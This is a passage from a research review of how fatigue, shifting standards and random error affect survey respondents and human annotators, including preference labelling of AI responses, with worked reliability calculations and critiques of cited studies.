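These hourly figures are extrapolations, since the random order moved each section by half an hour at most. The food questions began after about 91 minutes in one version of the interview and 116 minutes in another. The estimated fall in food spending over those 25 minutes is about 10%. The experiment provides no evidence about the first 75 minutes, because none of the reordered sections came that early.

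Other experiments found that people gave less complete answers to later questions even in shorter interviews. In Ethiopia, researchers phoned mothers to ask what they had eaten, and asked some of them these questions 15 minutes later in the interview. Jeong and colleagues report that the delay lowered the measured variety of the mothers' diets by 8–17%, and the share who appeared to eat at least four kinds of food by 28%. Reports of meat, eggs and other animal foods, which people ate less often, fell by 40%, while reports of fruit and vegetables fell by only 11%.

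*Are we done yet?* describes an experiment in Ghana that varied the order in which respondents were asked about each household member's work. Moving a person one place down the list reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%. Overall, the survey missed about one in 12 activities, but closer to one in nine for women and young people. These groups tended to come later in the list, and more of their activities went unreported than those of other people at the same position. Fatigue can therefore bias comparisons between groups even when the interview is the same for everyone.

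Some experiments found no effect of question position. Jeong and colleagues cite one by Rachid Laajaj and Karen Macours, who gave farmers in western Kenya tests of cognitive, non-cognitive and technical skills in random order. A test's position made no difference to the answers. In Bangladesh, researchers asked 3,931 people what their households owned, either about 5 minutes into an interview or about 70 minutes in. People reported an average of about 11.5 kinds of asset. Those asked early reported only 0.15 more than those asked late, which was not a statistically significant difference. The reported values did not differ significantly for any of the 41 kinds of asset. An unplanned analysis did find differences among people with less than six years of schooling and among those from larger households.

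### Why interviews and choice tasks give different results

Session length explains part of the difference. The interviews in Liberia and Malawi had already lasted more than an hour when the randomised sections began, while the one in Bangladesh was nearly over by then. But length can't explain all of it, because the effects in Ethiopia appeared after an extra 15 minutes on the phone. Jeong and colleagues also ran phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes, in which people were roughly 9% less likely to report buying any given food when the spending questions came about 11 minutes later.

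The effect of fatigue also depends on the kind of question. A person listing last month's purchases has to search her memory, and the list will be too short if she gives up early, whereas choosing between two candidates requires only what is on the screen. In Liberia and Malawi, an extra hour reduced reports of food by 12% and of other everyday purchases by 15%, but reports of durable goods by less than 1%, since people hardly need to search their memories to know whether they own a bicycle. The results for possessions are therefore fairly similar there and in Bangladesh, even though the Liberia and Malawi experiment became known for finding fatigue and the Bangladesh experiment for finding none.

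Jeong and colleagues are more cautious about memory as an explanation. They saw declines in both memorable and forgettable categories, and they suspect that some people were trying to finish sooner. In their interviews, each "yes" led to more questions, which people could skip by saying "no". Someone who reported receiving money, for example, then had to say who had sent it, where the sender lived, how much it was and whether it came by mobile phone.

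The phone respondents had already completed several rounds, so they had had plenty of time to learn that "no" was quicker. If they had used this trick from the start of each call, their answers to late questions should have been no worse than their answers to early ones. The late answers were worse, which Jeong and colleagues take as a sign of mental strain. But respondents may know the trick and use it only once they are tired, so this result can't rule out satisficing. In Bangladesh, a "yes" also led to further questions, but people reported as many assets late as early, so a chance to skip questions is evidently not enough by itself to spoil the answers.

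Interviewers also get tired, and may read a list faster towards the end or stop prompting for more items. Jeong and colleagues could not separate this from respondents' fatigue. Online choice tasks have no interviewer, so interviewer fatigue would not affect them.

Finally, household surveys and choice experiments measure different kinds of error. Forgotten purchases all lower the total in a household survey, so even modest fatigue visibly biases the result. In a choice experiment, a tired person who chooses at random sometimes still picks the better option, and her mistakes partly cancel out in the average. Choice experiments would therefore look more stable than household surveys even if people were equally tired in both.

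### Ratings of AI responses

Ratings on a scale can also drift as people become stricter or more lenient. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, studied a long survey in which people rated the tasks that make up a job, for example by how important or frequent each was. The survey presented blocks of tasks in random order. Tasks that came later got lower and less varied ratings. For two of the three kinds of rating, the decline was steeper among people who did not finish the survey, so an analysis that drops unfinished surveys would underestimate the problem.

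Comparisons protect against part of this, since an annotator who becomes five points stricter with everything still prefers the same response in any pair. The shrinking variation is more worrying, because someone who gives nearly everything the same rating is no longer distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports the experiment closest to preference labelling. In it, 94 people judged 20 pairs of AI responses in random order. Some read the responses and others heard them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100, then chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. Sessions averaged 27 minutes for text and 47 minutes for audio.

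Average ratings showed no trend over the 20 pairs (p = 0.96), but people got faster. In the fitted trends, the last pair took about 43% less time than the first for text, and about 26% less for audio, where participants had to play each clip in full. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people had become more efficient without putting in less effort, and that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

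A stable average is weak evidence for that. Suppose an annotator starts by rating good responses 90 and bad ones 60, but later rates everything 75. Her average stays the same, but her ratings no longer distinguish good responses from bad. Something similar happened in one of the follow-up experiments, although not because of position. In a group of 22 people who heard the preceding conversation read out in a single voice, ten barely varied their ratings. The group's average rating of 82.5 looked fine, but its members hardly agreed about which responses were better.

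A better test would compare how much annotators agree with one another at the start and end of a session. Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. For a single annotator, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. They adjusted these figures for the position of each pair but did not report agreement separately for early and late pairs.

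The closest test came in the follow-up experiments, which found no significant difference between groups in how the gap between the two ratings in a pair changed over the session. But this gap does not measure agreement, since two annotators can both give wide gaps in opposite directions. The only attention check came at the beginning of the session, so it could not catch people who stopped concentrating later. The data are public, and each response has about nine ratings from people who saw it at different points, so other researchers could compare agreement in the first ten pairs with agreement in the last ten.

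### What this means for asking about preferences

When a system asks a user 10 or 20 questions about her own preferences, her task is much like the one in the conjoint and transport surveys. She chooses between options in front of her, each answer takes the same effort, and the session lasts minutes. It is therefore reasonable to treat her reliability as roughly constant, except perhaps on the first question, where practice would help. The main reason to stop early is to save her time and patience. However, the 1994 survey suggests that her answers may get worse if the system keeps showing her the same few alternatives.

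Paid annotation shares only some of these features. An annotator comparing two responses doesn't have to remember what she bought last month, but she may have to read several long texts for each answer and work for hours a day over many weeks. None of the choice or rating experiments here covers these conditions, so the evidence has to come from records of annotators at work. An annotator paid a flat rate per comparison also has a reason to hurry, like a respondent who can shorten an interview by saying "no".

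Some task designs make annotation more like these interviews. If an annotator must explain each preference but can skip the explanation by choosing "tie", she may choose it more often as she tires. Asking her to list every factual error in a response is an open question like those in Liberia and Malawi, where people listed fewer items as the interview went on. If she did the same, responses she saw late in the day would appear to contain fewer errors, and a reward model trained on her lists would score them too highly. Randomising the order would spread this bias evenly over the responses, but it would not recover the errors she missed.

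## Records of annotators at work

Records of real labelling projects cover weeks or months of work, but nobody assigned workloads at random. Annotators mostly chose when to start, rest and quit, and in some projects the items changed over time, so fatigue isn't necessarily the cause of a fall in quality.

### Months of crowd work

The largest of these records comes from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk helped to build. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million annotations. Workers described parts of an image, wrote questions and answers about it, or verified other people's questions and answers. Collecting the descriptions took nine months, and each of the other jobs took three.

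The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, each of which was a set of annotations that took three or four minutes.

| Job | Workers included | Their share of all annotations | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 of 2,674 | 94.5% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 70.5% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verification | 177 of 3,913 | 66.3% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

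Accuracy is the share of written work that a majority of other workers judged correct or, for verification, how often a worker's vote matched the majority. Hata and colleagues conclude that long-term workers show no significant fatigue, even though the median worker on image descriptions put in about 23 hours and the busiest 1% about 45 eight-hour days.

Workers differed from one another more than they changed over time. Among those who completed at least 200 question-and-answer tasks, a worker's accuracy on her first five tasks predicted her accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points for a prediction that everyone was equally accurate. A project may therefore improve its labels more by choosing accurate workers than by replacing those who have worked for a long time.

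These results don't show that people stay accurate throughout a long day. Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each worker's whole career. Suppose a worker does 35 tasks on each of ten evenings, and her accuracy falls steadily from 99% at the start of each evening to 95% at the end. Each tenth of her career then contains one full evening, with an average accuracy of 97%, so her accuracy appears constant.

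The workers could also stop whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues suggest that workers may have taken breaks or left when tired, which would explain the steady accuracy. An annotator on a fixed eight-hour shift can't do this, so the result may not apply to her.

Accuracy does not reveal some kinds of low effort. About 7% of the long-term workers on image descriptions, and 2% of those on questions and answers, resorted to generic sentences that suited almost any image, which counted as correct because they were true. Across all the long-term workers, the share of two-word phrases that were unique within a pair of consecutive tasks fell from 82% to 78% for descriptions and from 61% to 54% for questions. An annotator comparing AI responses could also save effort, for instance by always choosing the longer one, and there is no image to check her choices against.

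### Three students and 3,565 tweets

In a much smaller project, the annotators agreed less and less as the work went on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* describes three students who labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between March and May.

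The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their version of kappa sets chance agreement at one in five because there were five labels. Kappa was 0.92 in the first batch, meaning that any two students chose the same label for about 94% of tweets. By the seventh batch it had fallen to 0.60, or about 68% of tweets. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches.

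Fatigue is one possible explanation, given the lengthening runs of identical labels mentioned earlier, but runs of this length can also arise by chance. If labels follow one another at random, the average run length is 1 / (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squares of each label's share. The finished dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average of about 1.6. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.85, close to the longest averages in the study. To detect careless labelling, the researchers would need to compare the runs in each batch with those expected by chance from that batch's mix of labels.

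Even runs longer than chance would produce don't prove fatigue. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that an annotator's label can depend on the one she gave just before, which could lengthen runs from the first hour.

The students' speed isn't clear evidence of fatigue either. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they didn't. They also took more and longer breaks in the later batches, which should have reduced ordinary tiredness, though perhaps not boredom.

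Harder tweets could also have lowered agreement. The researchers found that agreement barely depended on a tweet's length or on how confidently software identified its language as Setswana. But most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", often because a tweet was indirect or ironic, and short tweets can be as ironic as long ones. The paper reports in one place that this confusion increased in later batches, but in another that it was stable and that the decline in agreement came from all pairs of labels. Even at a constant rate, the number of these disagreements would have risen, because the later period had 2,000 tweets and the earlier one 1,565.

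Agreement was most closely related to how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Drift could produce this pattern. If each student's idea of "negative" shifts from week to week, two students who label the same tweet weeks apart are more likely to apply different standards. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, that people who label at the same time share a context and have had no sessions in between to change their criteria.

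Exams are another possible explanation for the disagreement. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of a university quarter, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. Busy students may have spread their work over more days and taken less care over it. In that case, the pressure would have caused both the time gap and the disagreement.

A simpler explanation, suggested by the 901 tweets in the top row, is that the annotators may have discussed the tweets as they worked. All three labelled each of these tweets within a minute. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, that would happen so often only if they worked at the same time and almost in step. According to the paper, they labelled independently and couldn't see one another's labels, but that wouldn't have stopped them from talking if they sat together. Any two of them agreed on over 98% of these tweets. In the repeated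 judgments of AI responses described earlier, people agreed with themselves only 68% of the time, though the task was different.

Without these 901 tweets, the average kappa is about 0.68, not far above the 0.60 to 0.64 of the last three batches. If the students did confer early on, the high agreement in the first batches was misleading, and agreement fell partly because they began to work separately.

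The cause matters because the researchers recommend having annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in real time. Either would probably raise agreement, but if agreement rises because annotators confer, three matching labels may contain little more information than one.

### Standards that shift during the work

Agreement between people can't show whose standard has moved. Some records instead track how often people use a particular label. *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation (Beck, 2025), reports on people who labelled statements for hate speech and offensive language. The more statements they had already labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small.

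This could be drift, if reading many offensive statements makes the next one seem milder, or satisficing, if people find it easier to let a statement pass. In another of Beck's studies, people checked labels they believed an AI system had produced. They were less likely to correct a label when reporting an error meant they also had to supply the right value. This shows that extra work can discourage people from reporting a problem, but not that it caused the change in the hate-speech labels.

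The timing of a change in an annotator's marking rate can help to separate drift in their standard from fatigue. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators read passages from research papers in random order and marked some as annoying. One annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate for one group of passages was flat within each batch, but rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which came on a different day. Fatigue should build within a sitting and ease overnight, so a jump between days looks more like a new standard. The second batch also came after an analysis of the first, which may have changed what the annotator noticed.

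An annotator's standards can also shift within minutes. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) mentions an annotator who, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to score the next texts as less subjective. If a project puts its most opinionated texts first, this effect could look like drift caused by the length of the session. Random order prevents this systematic trend, but individual scores still depend on the texts that came before.

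### Labelling the output of AI systems

Records of people judging AI output contain little evidence about fatigue. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, asked ten people at a technology company to label conversations between customers and a chatbot. They write in their conclusion that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. However, each person labelled for only two periods of 25 minutes, in a visit of about 75 minutes, and the study includes no measure of fatigue. Everyone completed more labels in the second period than in the first. The one-hour figure is therefore an impression, and a project shouldn't use it to limit session length.

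*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives a rate of decline for preference labelling. Fifteen annotators judged pairs of AI responses. Five of them did so by choosing one response from each pair, and the "quality" of this group's work fell by 0.08 per hour. The paper doesn't define quality or say how long the sessions were. If the figure meant eight percentage points of reliability, an annotator who started at 80% would be close to guessing after four hours, which is hard to reconcile with the steadiness of Hata and colleagues' workers. The figure is too weak to use in a stopping rule because each group had only five people and quality is undefined.

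*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed annotators on each pair of AI-written texts to monitor fatigue. One annotator was unusually fast. The researchers kept this person's answers, partly because the pace stayed steady and partly because leaving them out changed the overall results by no more than 1.9 percentage points. Neither reason shows that the answers were good. Someone who picks the left-hand text every five seconds also keeps a steady pace, and one careless annotator among several may barely affect the overall results. But speed alone doesn't show carelessness either, since Hata and colleagues' verification workers became about 25% faster with no loss of accuracy.

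Most preference datasets record too little about annotators' work to analyse fatigue well. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they often include the time of each judgment but identify the annotator less reliably. They usually leave out how long the annotator had been working, when they took breaks and what they had already read. The paper proposes looking for changes within each annotator's sessions, after accounting for the topic, the version of the AI model and any change in the instructions. For example, if several annotators' choices shift on the day new instructions arrive, the instructions are a more likely cause than fatigue.

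Such checks matter because collecting more data doesn't remove a shift that many annotators share. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, 20% of comparisons come from annotators whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. This raises the preference for that kind of response by 3 percentage points across the whole dataset, however many comparisons the project collects.

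### How self-selection and changing items distort the record

Fatigue may not show in a project's average reliability if better annotators stay longer. Suppose half of the annotators are 90% reliable and the other half 70%. The less reliable half leave after 100 comparisons each. The others do 100 more, and although fatigue lowers their reliability to 86%, the project's average rises from 80% to 86%.

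*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes this effect on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where the asker can accept one answer as the best. Across all sessions, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted. But among sessions with the same number of answers, later answers were less likely to be accepted. The overall trend was misleading because people who wrote more answers per session also wrote better ones.

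Reddit comments show a similar decline. Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, analysed about 40 million comments from one month, counting a new session whenever a user had paused for more than an hour. Longer sessions began with better comments. After the researchers adjusted for session length and differences between users, each successive comment in a session was about 2% shorter than the one before and drew about 6% fewer replies. The decline disappeared when they shuffled the comments within sessions.

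*Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) warns that analysts miss important patterns of this kind unless they divide activity into sessions. Hata and colleagues analyzed whole careers without dividing them this way.

However, comparing sessions of equal length can make steady work look like a decline. Suppose an annotator is 80% reliable throughout, learns immediately whether each answer was accepted, and quits after her first rejection. In every session of four answers, the first three are accepted and the fourth is rejected. Shuffling the answers removes this pattern too, so the test can't be used to tell fatigue from quitting after a bad result. A safer comparison leaves out the end of each session, for example by using only the first 20 answers and the next 20 from people who gave at least 60.

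Hata and colleagues showed in an experiment that paid workers do quit for this reason. They randomly assigned workers on a verification job to a required accuracy of either 96% or 70%, measured on questions with known answers, and let some of them see their score. The requirement made no significant difference to accuracy. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below it. With the 70% requirement, almost everyone who fell below it carried on, and many recovered to above 96%. A strict quality check can therefore keep a project's average accuracy high by driving people away.

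The choice of items can also produce a decline that looks like fatigue. Stack Exchange users decide which questions to answer, and someone who starts with the ones she knows best will give worse answers later even if she isn't tired. Annotators usually have less choice, but the project may change which items they get.

This happened in a study by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They asked 2,033 people to compare clips of a simulated figure that was learning to stand, walk or run. Labelling took place in ten rounds, and the figure trained on the answers between rounds. Agreement, measured with another version of kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Agreement could have risen without the annotators becoming more careful, because the figure's early movements were nearly random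 and later pairs more often contained one clearly better attempt.

Higher agreement didn't make the answers more useful for training. Figures trained on people's answers did better after the first round than figures trained on answers computed from the task's official score, but worse after the last round. At standing, they ended up with 61% of the benchmark score, compared with 96% for figures trained on the computed answers. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to guide the figure once its movements were close to the goal. Fatigue might have produced the same result, but they don't report how each person's answers changed during a session. People could stop at any time and gave from 1 to 1,897 answers each.

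A project can avoid much of this ambiguity during ordinary work by shuffling the items across the whole period, recording breaks, and randomly assigning annotators to one-hour or three-hour sessions. Those working in the third hour would then be a random sample of the people who started, apart from any who quit early.

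## Asking the same person the same question again

When two annotators prefer different responses, one of them may be careless or their tastes may differ, and preferences have no answer key to settle which. Asking one person the same question twice removes differences between people from the comparison, so it is the most direct way to measure reliability. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking preference annotators against an expert's labels with checking them against their own earlier labels. In its calculations, the annotator's own labels are the better check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when people are almost evenly split between the two responses.

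### What a repeat measures

Someone who is 80% reliable, and whose mistakes are independent, gives the same answer twice 68% of the time, as calculated earlier. The calculation also works in reverse. If she repeats herself with probability a, her reliability is

r = ½ × (1 + √(2a − 1)).

If she repeats herself only 50% of the time, she may as well be guessing.

Memory makes this estimate too high. If she repeats a quarter of her earlier answers from memory, her agreement rises from 68% to 76%, and the formula gives a reliability of 86%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings and using a different session where possible. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which researchers waited before repeating a question and reversed the order of the two responses. Reversing the order exposes annotators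 who always pick the left-hand response.

Repeating a question after a delay, or with the responses in reverse order, doesn't expose an annotator who always picks the longer response, because she answers consistently even if she hasn't read either one. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a check that needs no repeats. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. This prevents annotators from repeating an earlier answer from memory, but the annotator who always picks the longer response still passes. Someone who guesses on all three pairs passes three times out of four.

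How consistently people repeat their answers also depends on which items are repeated. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents and came across the same phrases again weeks or months later. The expert's decisions on these phrases matched the earlier ones more than 99% of the time. According to the paper, this is an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

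### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The two studies began with 30 and 82 people, who faced 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six scenarios were repeated in every session, appearing once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The patients could swap sides and their features could change order, to make the repeats harder to recognise.

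The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched the choice she made more often. The table covers the 19 and 52 people whose answers they analysed.

| Repeated scenarios | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, three clear cases | 99% or more | about 99% |
| Study One, two intermediate cases | 92% | 94–95% |
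| Study One, one controversial case | 59% | 90% |
| Study Two, three clear cases | over 99% | 99% or more |
| Study Two, three controversial cases | 53–72% | 86–88% |

According to the paper's abstract, answers to controversial scenarios changed about 10–18% of the time, although the figures for individual scenarios are 10–14%. Both ranges make people look more consistent than asking them only twice would. For example, someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time gives two different answers in 24% of pairs. Someone who guesses 20 times still gives her most common answer about 59% of the time on average, because she usually picks one patient more often by chance.

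Stability also varied widely between people, from 50% to 100% on the controversial scenarios. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave consistent answers to every repeated scenario. A system that assumes everyone is equally reliable would ask the steady people too many questions and the unsteady ones too few.

Haste doesn't explain the changes. In the second study, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, against 6 seconds when they kept to it. Accidental selections don't explain much either, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

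People changed their answers more often in close calls. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. Among the controversial scenarios, a person's answers were less stable when her scores for the two patients were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). Part of this correlation may be circular, since the repeated answers were also used to estimate the weights, but the pattern fits the logistic response model. Adaptive systems tend to move towards close calls, so reliability measured on randomly chosen questions will overstate the reliability of the answers they collect.

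The researchers trained a separate model on each of a participant's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs (80.9% in the first study and 79.6% in the second). Models of an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on 88–89%. The researchers took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The second study could also have shown whether people contradict themselves less within a session than between sessions, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

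Random error alone could produce that gap. The imaginary participant never makes a mistake, so her sessions would look more alike than those of a real person with equally fixed preferences. A fairer benchmark would be an imaginary participant who makes mistakes at the rate estimated from the repeated scenarios.

Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, which the paper calls surprising because models of the same person didn't agree much more often. But the researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, so these models had up to ten times as much data and should have been less noisy. The comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

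### Separating random error, fatigue and drift

Repeated questions can show why answers change if a project varies when it asks them. Suppose an annotator marks AI responses as acceptable or not, half of them are acceptable by her standard, and she starts out 80% reliable. The project shows her some responses twice early in a session, some twice late, and some once early and once late. In the table, fatigue lowers her reliability to 60% late in the session. Drift leaves her reliability at 80%, but she comes to accept 20 in every 100 responses that her original standard would have rejected.

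| | Same answer, both early | Same answer, both late | Same answer, one early and one late | Changes per 100 early–late repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 68% | 68% | 68% | 16 to "accept", 16 to "reject" |
| Fatigue | 68% | 52% | 56% | 22 to "accept", 22 to "reject" |
| Drift | 68% | 68% | 61% | 26 to "accept", 14 to "reject" |

In this example, only fatigue makes the annotator contradict herself more often late in the session, and only drift makes her change her answers mostly in one direction.

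The direction of the changes can mislead when one label is rare. If only 10% of responses are acceptable by her standard, the same fatigue produces 30 changes to "accept" and 14 to "reject", because guessing pushes her answers towards an even split. The pairs she is shown twice late on can still be used to tell fatigue from drift, since she agrees with herself on 52% of them under fatigue and 68% under drift.

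Errors can also favor one option for other reasons. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, 300 people chose between money for themselves and money for someone else. Some saw plain amounts, while others had to add two numbers to work out each amount. Those who had to add responded less to the size of the payments and chose the other person's payment significantly more often.

A similar shift appeared when participants only had to say which of two numbers was larger, a task that involves no altruism. The sums therefore probably changed how people perceived the amounts, not how much they cared about others. If tiredness also made the amounts harder to take in, an annotator's choices could shift in one direction while her values stayed the same.

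A systematic change in someone's answers can also be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares labels that people gave the same texts before and after a long annotation job, and treats the change as a sign that they became more skilled. If they did, the later labels are the ones to keep.

Some changes follow a pattern that counting matching answers would miss. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the role of each, then did it again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The labels followed much the same sequence both times, but shifted by one step.

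### Hidden repeats in a labelling job

Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* judged some passages twice without being told which. In each of two batches, 40 passages from early in the order reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated passages (76%), and the other to 67 (84%).

Few of the changes were reversals. The annotators could answer "annoying", "legitimate" or "unsure", and 22 of the 32 changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it. The other changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it.

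The researchers tested for drift by checking whether changes to and from "annoying" were balanced, and found no significant imbalance for either annotator (p = 1 and p = 0.5). But the test had little chance of finding one. Two changes in the same direction still give p = 0.5, and an annotator would need at least six changes to reach the usual 5% threshold, even if they all went in the same direction.

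The repeats also came back within the same batch, so they could not detect a shift between batches. The only visible sign of drift was between batches, when the second annotator's marking rate jumped from one to the next. To detect drift from week to week, a project needs to repeat items in different weeks.

The annotators' impressions were unreliable. The first annotator felt that the passages became more annoying with exposure, but neither the repeats nor this annotator's overall marking rate showed a net increase.

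### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, including PRISM, which contains people's ratings of AI responses on a scale up to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello".

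These cases show that large changes happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores. They attributed 25 of the 44 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. They based these judgments largely on content. For example, they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they reasoned that a greeting gives nobody grounds for a strong preference. The scores can't confirm these judgments, since someone who wasn't paying attention could have given the same ones.

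The other dataset, PluriHarms, has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared ratings of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Two of these comparisons illustrate the difference between balanced and one-sided changes:

- For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave harm ratings more than 30 points apart. The average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out.
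- For two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings that far apart. Here the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording moved people in one direction, and collecting more ratings of either version would not correct it.

The paper's best-known result is about the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median of this measure. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although the abstract gives the shift as more than 13.

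The researchers also simulated votes by five randomly chosen annotators on whether each prompt was harmful. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The abstract says that filtering changes the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but doesn't explain how this figure relates to the two counts.

Variation within a theme is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. A theme can include both mild and serious requests, and an annotator who distinguishes them will give more varied ratings than one who rates them all 95. Filtering on this measure could remove the more discerning annotators and keep the harshest, which would also raise the average rating. A measure based on exact repeats would avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves the reward model.

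### Error, a change of mind or no preference

A changed answer can mean that the person made a mistake, changed her mind, or never had a settled preference. The right response is different in each case.

If the person made a mistake, asking again helps, although it is usually not worth the effort when she values the two options almost equally. That exception doesn't apply when the choice affects other people. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that someone may be indifferent between two kidney patients even though the choice matters to the patients.

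If the person changed her mind, averaging her old and new answers gives a preference she may never have held. The system should give the later answers more weight, and may need to ask again about matters it had treated as settled, as in Keswani and colleagues' simulations. The stability score in the kidney studies can't identify people who changed their minds. Someone who chose patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five scores 50%, as does someone who alternated between them throughout, but only the first seems to have changed her mind.

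If a person has no settled preference, asking her more questions can make the system overconfident. Suppose the person in the two-option example answers at random, while the system assumes that she is 80% reliable and stops at a 95% threshold. It asks six questions on average, compared with 3.7 for someone with a real preference, and always ends up assigning at least 96% probability to one option. Either option suits her, so she loses only the time and effort of answering. In paid annotation, however, the reward model is trained on her answers along with everyone else's.

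One objection is that an unstable preference may still be a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They want to separate this case from cases where there is no preference to measure, or where the answers depend on the wording or order of the options. When a preference depends on context, repeating the identical question is of limited use. Asking it in several ways shows whether the person leans towards A regardless of the wording.

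Answers to the clear cases in the kidney studies hardly ever changed, which rules out the most extreme view, that people answer moral questions at random. For the controversial cases, random error and preferences constructed on the spot would both make answers slower and less stable when the choice is close.

The time between repeats could help distinguish the explanations. If people make random errors around a fixed preference, two answers should agree as often a week apart as an hour apart, once people have forgotten their first answer. If they change their minds, agreement should fall as the gap grows. If they construct their answers on the spot, agreement should depend more on the wording and the surrounding questions than on the gap. In the second kidney study, people answered the repeated questions twice per session for up to ten sessions, which provides the data needed to compare different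 gaps.

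## Stopping rules that allow for fatigue and drift

A stopping rule can allow for fatigue if its response model lets reliability depend on how many answers the person has already given. Let r(t) be the reliability of her t-th answer. An answer of "A" multiplies the odds on A by r(t) / (1 − r(t)), and an answer of "B" divides them by the same factor. This factor is 4 at 80% reliability, 2.3 at 70% and 1.5 at 60%.

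The table shows how this affects the two-option example. The figures here and later for this example are original calculations from its assumptions, not published results.

| Reliability | Information from one answer, options equally likely | EVOI at the start (belief 60%) | Belief in A after two "A" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 2.0 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 1.0 | 89% |
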